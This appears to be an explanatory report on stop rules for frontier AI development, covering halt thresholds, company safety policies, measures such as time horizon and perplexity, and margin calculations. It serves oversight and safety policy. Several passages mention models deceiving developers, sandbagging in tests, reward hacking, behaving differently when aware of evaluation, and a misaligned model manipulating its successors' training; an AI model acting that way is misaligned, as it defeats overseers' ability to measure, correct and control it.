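# Circuit breakers for frontier AI development: what a stop mechanism needs and how to track its measurements across model versions

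## What a development circuit breaker is and what parts it needs

A development circuit breaker is a rule, fixed in advance, that halts the training or internal use of an AI model when a measured quantity crosses a set level. The quantity might be a model's score on a test of hacking skill, the share of trials in which it misbehaves, or the speed at which each new model improves on the last. These rules apply to frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and to the few companies that build them. Many of these companies have published safety policies that include some promise to stop, and two, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused training in 2026. But a promise to stop is only one part of the mechanism, and the policies often leave the other parts vague.

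The most important part of the definition is "fixed in advance". The need to halt tends to arise at a bad time, when the company has paid for the computers, a launch date is close and a competitor is perhaps weeks behind. People who want to carry on will then find reasons why the result isn't as bad as it looks, and some of those reasons may be good. A company that has already written down the threshold and the response has less to argue about than one that relies on its leaders to stop a project when they get worried.

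### The stock-market comparison

Stock exchanges use a rule of this kind. US exchanges halt all trading when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. The US government's investor page *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* lists the thresholds as 7%, 13% and 20%. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, but the same fall later in the day doesn't stop it. A fall of 20% at any hour ends trading for the day. The halt is automatic, as the legal news site JD Supra notes. When a fall triggered one on 9 March 2020, nobody had to decide whether it was serious enough to stop trading or when to reopen.

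Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?* describes the first version, from 1988, which halted trading for an hour after a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average and for two hours after a 400-point fall. The exchanges later switched to percentages. A fixed 250-point threshold would have become stricter as the index rose, because the same fall would have been a smaller percentage drop.

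The comparison with AI holds for the published levels, the automatic halt and the known terms of reopening, but not much beyond that. An index is a public number that updates all day, whereas a company has to test its model to find out what it can do, and the test may be wrong. Markets can reopen after a set time because a panic may pass in 15 minutes, but a model that can break into secure computers will still be able to do so two weeks later, so a halt in AI development has to end on evidence. The market rule also misses slow declines. Five daily falls of 6% in a row would take about 27% off the index without triggering a halt, because the exchanges recalculate the levels from each day's close. An AI rule that compared each model only with its predecessor would likewise miss a large change that built up in small steps.

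### If-then commitments

AI companies have mostly written their rules in a looser form, the if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, starts from a "tripwire capability", something a model can do that triggers the need for extra safeguards. If a model has capability X, the company must have safeguards Y in place. The newsletter Transformer credits the idea to Karnofsky, the researcher Paul Christiano, the UK government and METR, an organisation that tests AI models, among others. The approach is attractive because models without the capability don't need the burdensome precautions. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, an early proposal for halts across the industry, similarly argue that the trigger separates their scheme from a general moratorium on frontier AI.

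Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that grew out of this idea. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tracks and prepares for capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

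A development circuit breaker is an if-then commitment in which the "then" is a halt. Most if-then commitments call for something milder. In the typical case given by the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a developer adds security, deployment controls and monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices build and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In 2025, several companies responded with heightened safeguards when new models set off early warnings or when the companies could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. A halt is usually reserved for cases in which the safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy included a pause for the same situation, though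 later revisions have loosened it.

### What a development circuit breaker is not

A company can commit to withholding a model from release without committing to stop developing it. xAI, for instance, requires that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry before deployment, and that its dishonesty rate stay below 1 in 2 on a test called MASK, but neither condition stops xAI from training the model further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve company policies, finds conditions for halting deployment in nine policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, xAI and the Korean company Naver have conditions only for halting deployment, while NVIDIA and the coding start-up Magic have them only for halting development.

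METR gives two reasons for halting development itself, not just withholding a release. First, withholding a release protects the public from misuse of the product, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying the model from the company's servers. Second, developers may be able to detect and fix some faults, such as a model learning to deceive them, only during training.

Switching off a product already in use is also different from stopping development, because the company may still be training its successor. Bengio and colleagues list shutdown among the steps a company can take when it sees signs of danger in a running system. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined included two separate responses: replacing the model customers use with a weaker one, and pausing the training of any model at least as capable until security was adequate for it.

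The third confusion comes only from a shared name. In 2024, researchers introduced a training technique called "circuit breakers", which alters a model's internal activity so that its output breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful. The technique interrupts an answer and has no bearing on whether a company continues training.

### Where in a model's development a halt could fall

Bengio and colleagues describe the stages in which developers build a frontier model. After developers gather and clean the data, they pretrain the model, which learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it. A pretraining run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To halt a run, the developer would stop at a checkpoint, a saved copy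 of the partly trained model, and leave the chips idle or give them other work.

Post-training follows pretraining. One of its methods is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it doesn't. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and assign the reward. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model does what they intended, so this stage has natural stopping points. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains in capability since the start of 2025 have increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when in use. A circuit breaker that covered only pretraining would therefore miss a good part of the growth in capability.

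The developer then connects the model to search, memory, tools for running code, and "scaffolding", which is software that lets it plan and carry out long tasks. New scaffolding can make a model more capable without any change to its weights. For a circuit breaker, any change to weights, tools or surrounding software that could alter the measured quantity therefore has to count as a new model version, whether or not the company releases the result.

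Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, including for AI research, before release or instead of it. Outsiders know little about this stage. Anthropic's policy identifies it as the setting where a misaligned model could do the most damage in the near term, because a model working inside an AI company may get the chance to manipulate the training of its successors and the evidence about their safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the company's own halts that summer applied to reinforcement learning and to research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet. Public release is the last stage, so a rule that applies only to release does not stop any of the earlier stages.

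### The seven parts

In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that AI labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It is easy to agree with a statement this general, because leaving "sufficiently" and "pause" undefined leaves nearly all the decisions open. A working rule has to spell out those decisions, which fall into seven parts. The list draws on company policies, proposals for pauses and the market rule, but no single source sets it out in this form.

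The measured quantity is the number or finding that the rule depends on. Microsoft promises to pause if it identifies "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate", but that condition doesn't specify what to measure. Without a measured quantity, the decision to halt depends on who argues most persuasively at the time.

The next part is the trip level, the value at which work stops. It should be below the limit, which is the value a model must not pass without stated safeguards. The gap between the two is the margin. If a company sets the trip level at the limit, or sets no trip level, it will find problems too late. Alaga and Schuett call setting this level one of the most important and hardest parts of their scheme. They leave open how to set it low enough to stop dangerous models without halting harmless work.

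A test schedule sets which model versions the company tests and when. Naver aims to test every quarter, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. Microsoft makes a first check at least every six months. Without a schedule, a model can cross the level between tests and stay in training or in use for months before anyone checks it.

A circuit breaker also needs a named person or an automatic system with the authority to halt the run. Without one, people discuss an alarming result in meeting after meeting while the run continues.

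The scope of the halt is the list of activities that stop. Alaga and Schuett propose four: training the model that failed and any similar ones, deploying them, giving customers access to similar models already on the market, and publishing related research. They don't define "similar", which matters because if the scope is defined too loosely, a team can stop one run and continue much the same work in another.

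The restart condition is the evidence that must exist before work resumes. A halt without one ends when commercial pressure gets strong enough. It may also never begin, since managers will hesitate to call a halt they don't know how to end. Microsoft would wait "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk", but doesn't say how anyone would recognise that point.

The last part is a record of each result, the versions of the test and the model, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, the rule in force at the time and the decision that followed. Without it, nobody can tell a year later whether a score of 40 still means what it used to, or whether the company has moved the limit. Anthropic keeps something close to this for its decisions. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover notable changes in its safeguards since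 the previous report, and it logs revisions to the policy.

METR's comparison and the *International AI Safety Report* name several of these parts, though under other headings. Figures in brackets show how many of the twelve policies METR found each element in.

| Part | METR | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Capability thresholds (9); capability elicitation, the effort to bring out all a model can do (7) | Model evaluations |
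| Trip level | Capability thresholds (9), with no separate lower level | Risk thresholds; buffers between evaluations and thresholds |
| Test schedule | Timing and frequency of evaluations (9) | Frequency of evaluations |
| Authority to halt | In part: accountability (12) | In part: allocation of responsibility for risk |
| Scope of the halt | Conditions for halting deployment (9) and development (8) | Pausing development versus deleting weights |
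| Restart condition | No heading of its own; some halting clauses include one | No heading of its own; a safety case or analysis of remaining risk after safeguards |
| Record | In part: updating policies over time (12) | In part: documentation, such as the "system cards" that accompany new models |

The top rows match best. Neither document has a separate heading for restart conditions or for a record that keeps results comparable across model versions. METR's counts also date from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and they record whether a policy includes an element, not how strong that element is. METR counts NVIDIA among the eight companies with conditions for halting development because of a sentence about having "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which specifies no quantity or level. Bengio and colleagues find more broadly that company frameworks typically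 lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use.

Magic came closer than most to specifying a complete circuit breaker. Its policy checks a model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming skill, at the end of a training run. If the model scores above 50% before Magic has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, the company will halt further model development until those tests are ready. This covers five of the seven parts, and anyone could tell whether the company had complied. But the restart condition is weak, because Magic may resume once the tests exist, and a separate, much vaguer clause covers what happens if the model then does badly on them.

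## Choosing the quantity to measure

Magic's rule is easy to check, but a programming test isn't necessarily the right thing to measure. Skill at programming puzzles isn't dangerous in itself, and Magic used the score as a sign that more worrying abilities might have developed alongside it. Most circuit breakers use a proxy like this. If the proxy is poor, the rule will halt harmless models or let dangerous ones through, however firmly the company applies it.

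Four criteria help in choosing what to measure. The quantity should rise when the danger grows and stay the same when it doesn't. Developers should be able to measure it before the harm can happen, which for risks from internal deployment means before the model starts work inside the company. It should be hard to game, both for a company that wants to keep training and for a model that behaves differently when tested. A given value should also mean the same thing across model versions and companies. No candidate meets all four criteria, and the quantities that are easiest to measure early and to compare tend to be the least directly related to the harm.

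### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common estimate for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model learns from. A model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer chooses N and D in advance, so it knows the total before the run begins, and an operation is the same unit at every company. No other candidate does as well on early reading or on comparison.

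But compute is a poor measure of the hazard. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, so a fixed compute limit allows more dangerous models every year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, and METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's own research. That percentage is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But if METR is even roughly right, measuring compute would have shown ordinary growth in a year when the pace of progress doubled.

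Compute is more useful for forecasting within one training recipe. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that, when the ratio of training tokens to weights is fixed, a simple power law links training compute to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks. A company could use such a forecast to decide which runs need close testing. The forecast holds only while the recipe stays the same, and a company can get round a limit on pretraining compute by using more compute in post-training instead.

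### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A company that fears cyberattacks can have its model attack a practice network. Tests like this come closer to the harm than any general measure of capability, and most company policies rely on them. Their main weakness is that once a model completes nearly every task, the score can no longer show whether the next model is slightly or far more capable.

This happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, as *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* recounts. Anthropic had used test results to show that earlier models lacked the capabilities that its policy placed at "ASL-4", a level calling for stricter safeguards. Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so Anthropic fell back on a survey of 16 of its staff. A staff survey is a weak basis for a rule fixed in advance, though their judgement may well have been sound.

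A score that hasn't reached the ceiling can also mislead. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's. Test scores put models in order, but a rise of ten points may represent a small gain in ability or an enormous one. The paper points out that any success rate above zero on a task like making scientific breakthroughs would already be transformative. A company therefore has to find out what a model scoring 50% can do before setting a limit there, rather than choosing 50% because it looks like the middle.

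Developers can test for dangerous capabilities only once a model exists, and a half-trained model may do badly at long tasks that it will manage after post-training. The tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. Results are hard to compare between companies because many write their own tests and keep them private. They have good reason to do so, since a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill.

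### Time horizon

Time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that can be written as

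P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the length of the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes such tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the model's chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

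In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

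Time horizon tracks the automation of AI research better than it tracks other hazards, since many of the tasks resemble parts of that work, but the match is still loose. METR also tried tasks that need judgement, and its staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Figures from inside the companies are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026. That puts the task length at which the agents succeed half the time somewhere around two or three hours, well below 27 hours.

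*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, makes the same comparison at 80% success. Naam finds that on real work, models reach that rate only for tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long. The exact ratios are unreliable, because the OpenAI figure includes Naam's own adjustment and the longer estimates are projections from a general capability index. It is believable that those estimates are too long for real work, because METR's tasks are tidier and its task lengths suit a new hire better than somebody who already knows the project. A company that wrote "27 hours" into a rule would need to specify whether it meant the hours of a new hire or of somebody familiar with the project.

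Time-horizon estimates are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task set at the time. Correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

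ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current doubling time, such an error could shift the date a rule triggered by more than four months. The trend is therefore more reliable evidence than any single measurement, which matters for whether the pace of progress could serve as a trigger.

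The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can be harder at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

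To limit gaming, METR keeps many tasks private and checks runs for reward hacking, in which a model passes a task without doing the work. But Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, one of METR's main task sources, have public solutions. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't cover every model. Still, it applies the same method to models from many companies, which few tests of dangerous capabilities do.

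### Rates of bad behaviour

These quantities all measure what a model can do. A company may also want to halt development because of what a model tends to do, such as deceive its users or get around security controls. The natural measure is the share of trials in which the model misbehaves, like the dishonesty rate in xAI's policy.

The rate of misbehavior in trials tracks the hazard directly if the trials resemble real use, but it is a poor measure of rare events. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 trials, the usual 95% upper bound on its true rate is still about 3 in 1,000, which would allow about 3,000 incidents over a million internal tasks. The rate also leaves out severity, and a more capable model may misbehave half as often as its predecessor but do more damage each time.

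The figure depends heavily on the choice of scenarios, so it is hard to compare between companies and easy to game. A developer can train a model on situations like those in the test until the rate falls, without changing how the model behaves elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, can also lower the rate without any effort from the developer. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects evaluation awareness to increase further as models improve and today's methods of auditing a model's behaviour to get worse. He proposes measuring something much more basic.

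### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki called on AI companies to track perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and to agree on values that none of them would pass until they had better means of monitoring their models. During pretraining, a language model learns to assign a probability to every possible next token. To score it, the developer takes a text that was not in the training data and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

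log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where wᵢ is the token at position i and the sum runs over all N positions. Log-perplexity is thus the model's average error in predicting the next token, also called cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Perplexity itself is e raised to that power. A model that was always certain and always right would have a log-perplexity of 0. At 0.69 the perplexity is 2, which means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

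OpenAI's figures come from a fixed snapshot of its own internal code. The perplexities in this table follow from the formula.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What the companies reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation; the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | Close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
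| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities and later steps mostly bring them out. Benchmarks become outdated, since the tests that suited GPT-3 were too easy by the time of GPT-4, but researchers can keep measuring prediction error across generations. Pachocki also thinks that AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

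Under the proposed limit, developers would commit not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Further limits would follow, each with its own milestone.

Perplexity works very well as an early measure because a developer can calculate it with little compute at every checkpoint of a pretraining run, before anyone has turned the model into a working agent. It also reflects efficiency gains that a compute count misses, since an algorithm that gets more out of the same chips lowers perplexity without changing the number of operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal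 capacity, who considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

Comparing figures between companies is possible but awkward. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, reported the 0.819 for MAI-2 Base with OpenAI's permission. This figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used OpenAI's test data and the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Companies with different tokenizers would need a shared set of test data and another unit, such as bits per byte.

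Companies usually want a low perplexity, but a company approaching an agreed limit would want to keep its score above it. It could train less on code if the test consisted of code, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and improve the model in other ways.

### Objections to perplexity

OpenAI's models show how much capabilities can improve with little change in perplexity. As thezvi observes, the score hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. During that time OpenAI developed reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models, whose trend was two to three times as steep. A halt that depended on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that growth.

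Pachocki concedes the point and proposes limits that combine perplexity with other measurements. Pretraining has also become more important again, with large improvements since GPT-5.3. Both replies are reasonable, but they make perplexity one condition among several, and another shift towards post-training would make it a weaker measure again.

Nobody knows the lowest value that perplexity can reach, either. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some error, and as models approach that floor, smaller reductions will represent larger gains. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.40. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would then remove about a fifth of the avoidable error. If the floor were 0.60, the same step would remove more than two fifths. A committee trying to space limits sensibly couldn't tell which floor was right. Pachocki lists this problem too. Setting one limit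 at a time, slightly beyond the best existing model, would reduce the problem, because the companies could see what each step had brought before choosing the next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Pachocki agrees that this wasn't clear in advance, and argues that companies should therefore prepare before they reach 0.70, since it may bring abilities that nobody is testing for. That is a fair argument for having some limit, but it doesn't help in choosing between 0.72 and 0.70. The series also doesn't establish that lower perplexity caused the mathematical results, because, as thezvi points out, much else about the models improved over the same period. The evidence is a handful of points from one company, labelled after the event. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested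 that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

The proposal also isn't yet a rule. It specifies a quantity to measure and outlines a restart condition, but it gives nobody the authority to call a halt. Pachocki also named no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted. Its supporters see the proposal as a beginning. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits around, though companies would have to disclose the number before they could negotiate over it.

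### Why one number won't cover every hazard

Two models can have almost the same perplexity on OpenAI's code and still differ in how dangerous they are. If one was trained on a large library of biology papers and the other on data from which the developer had removed them, only the first might be of much help to somebody trying to make a pathogen. A developer could also post-train the same base model twice, making one version honest and the other deceptive towards its users. Because both versions share the same pretraining, they have the same pretraining score, and no limit on perplexity or compute could stop one without stopping the other.

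Abilities are uneven even within a single field. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that serve its models. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. An average over these abilities can stay low while one of them becomes dangerous.

General measures are better suited to deciding when to test for specific hazards. A company could track compute and perplexity throughout a run, pause at a stated value and then carry out the slower tests for each hazard. It would test for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and biological weapons. For the automation of AI research, it would measure time horizon and success rates on the company's real work, and for misalignment, rates of bad behaviour, with some allowance for evaluation awareness. Each of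 these quantities would need its own trip level, and crossing any one of them would have to trigger a halt. If the company combined them into a single index, a low score in biology could offset a high one in hacking.

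## Setting the level that triggers a halt

Suppose a company decides that no model may pass a certain time horizon until stronger safeguards are ready. If work stops only when a test returns that value, the halt will usually come too late. The model has been improving since the previous test and will keep improving while staff check the result and decide what to do. The test may also have understated the model's abilities. The trip level has to be far enough below the limit to allow for both the improvement and the possible underestimate.

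### Calculating the margin

In the worst case, a model scores just under the trip level, and work continues until the next test and through the delay between that test's result and a halt. If the measured quantity doubles at a steady rate, it will grow during that time by a factor of 2^((test interval + delay) ÷ doubling time). Dividing the limit by this factor gives the last safe value. A model above that value can pass the limit before the next test leads to a halt.

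Measurement error lowers the trip level further. Let s be the standard deviation of the test results, counted in doublings. An s of 0.5 means that a result is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.4. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 5% of results fall more than 1.645 standard deviations below the true value. Setting the trip level that far below the last safe value leaves a 5% chance that the test misses a model it needed to catch. In full,

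trip level = limit ÷ (2^((test interval + delay) ÷ doubling time) × 2^(1.645 × s))

A proposal on an online forum would have OpenAI halt when a model reaches a time horizon of two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. For illustration only, this example uses that horizon, about 330 working hours, as the limit. It also uses METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a delay of half a month and an s of 0.5.

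With quarterly tests, the time horizon can grow by a factor of 1.96 before a halt takes effect, so the last safe value is 168 hours. Dividing this by a further 1.77 to allow for error gives a trip level of about 95 hours. With monthly tests, the growth factor is 1.33 and the trip level rises to about 140 hours.

Public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026. On the same trend, they would reach 95 hours around the middle of 2027 and the limit about six and a half months later. Three of those months allow for the interval between tests, half a month for the delay, and three for measurement error. Better measurement can therefore save about as much time as more frequent testing.

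| Change to the quarterly example | Trip level |
|---|---|
| No change | 95 hours |
| Monthly tests | 140 hours |
| Measurement error halved (s = 0.25) | 126 hours |
| Measurement error nearly doubled (s = 0.95) | 57 hours |
| Doubling time halved, to 1.8 months | 48 hours |

The larger error is realistic. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which implies an s of about 0.95 if it is a 95% interval. METR has harder tasks now, but a company that assumed 0.5 would need to show that its measurements were that precise.

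A company also has to recalculate the trip level when the pace of progress changes. With the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025, the formula gives a trip level of 132 hours. If the company kept that level while the doubling time fell to 3.6 months, its chance of missing a model at the last safe value would rise from 5% to about 24%.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a numerical margin. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, and to leave a sixfold safety buffer. Fourfold growth between tests left a factor of 1.5 for error and delay. By May 2025 the margin had no number. Anthropic required a model's capabilities to be "sufficiently far away" from a threshold for the existing safeguards to remain appropriate.

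The formula assumes steady growth, but models improve in jumps. A new version that doubled the time horizon would use up more than half of the margin in the quarterly example. A cautious company would add an allowance for the largest jump it had seen.

### False halts and missed halts

A wider margin stops more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. The next table gives the chance that a single test triggers a halt, under the same illustrative assumptions.

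| True time horizon | Quarterly tests, trip level 95 hours | Monthly tests, trip level 140 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 3% | under 1% |
| 70 hours | 19% | 2% |
| 95 hours | 50% | 13% |
| 140 hours | 87% | 50% |
| 168 hours | 95% | 70% |
| 247 hours | over 99% | 95% |

With quarterly tests, a model with a true horizon of 70 hours has about a one in five chance of triggering a halt, even though it will take eight months to reach the limit if the trend continues. Monthly tests cut that chance to 2%. With monthly tests, the company can also keep developing a model with a horizon of 168 hours, because the last safe value is then 247 hours.

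Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. If the errors in successive monthly tests are independent, there is about a 42% chance that at least one test triggers a halt before the true horizon reaches 140 hours. Repeated tests also catch models that an earlier test missed. But repeating the tests won't reveal a flaw they all share, such as tasks that are unusually hard for AI.

The 5% chance of a miss is a choice that affects the quarterly trip level. Accepting only 1% would lower the level to about 75 hours, while accepting 20% would raise it to about 126. A false halt wastes computing time and may let a competitor get ahead, but a missed one could lead to irreversible harm, so there is a good case for tolerating several false halts to avoid one miss. After several false alarms, however, staff will be tempted to explain away the next alarm or ask for a higher trip level. A short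 first halt, just long enough to repeat the measurement, would reduce the time lost to false alarms.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two levels of capability in each of three areas. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

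| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle through connected equipment without a human |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without a human, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
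| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

At High, OpenAI requires security controls during development and, for the first two areas, protection against misuse before outside release.

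OpenAI promises a halt only at the Critical level, so the rule has no margin in the sense used here. The High level comes earlier and gives the company time to prepare, but it isn't a trip level, because crossing it doesn't halt anything. For AI self-improvement, the halt could come very late. Six months at five times the 2024 pace amounts to two and a half years of progress at the old rate before the condition is met. OpenAI also doesn't define how many months "several" means or how to decide that one model is a full generation ahead of another.

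OpenAI does allow for doubt when a model may be sandbagging, which means performing worse in a test than it would in real use. Testers must then either overcome the sandbagging or use "a conservative upper bound" of what the model could do. A model whose upper bound is above the threshold counts as having crossed it, even if its measured score is lower. This is mathematically the same as lowering the trip level to allow for error. OpenAI could apply the same rule to ordinary measurement error, which can hide a dangerous capability just as well.

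### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, has a threshold for automated AI research. A company meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has a more complex definition.

For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress in overall AI capabilities at twice each of two baseline rates. One is the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without them over an extended period of at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff, more compute or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, the trend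 must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration if it continues.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so the effective scale grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one, which makes the threshold 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. On the same baseline, the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level would be 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold growth, though OpenAI measures from 2024 and counts generations of models. A fixed buffer also lasts less time when progress is faster. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer would have lasted almost ten months at the normal pace and about five at the doubled one.

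Research needs computing time and good ideas as well as working hours, so doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae, METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because they came from quick Slack polls. Even if the estimates were right, the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

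Without the condition about the cause, the rule could have triggered a halt when reasoning models brought the steeper trend that Epoch AI found, even with no sign that AI was automating research. But faster progress leaves less time for testing whatever its cause, so a company might reasonably want a second rule without this condition.

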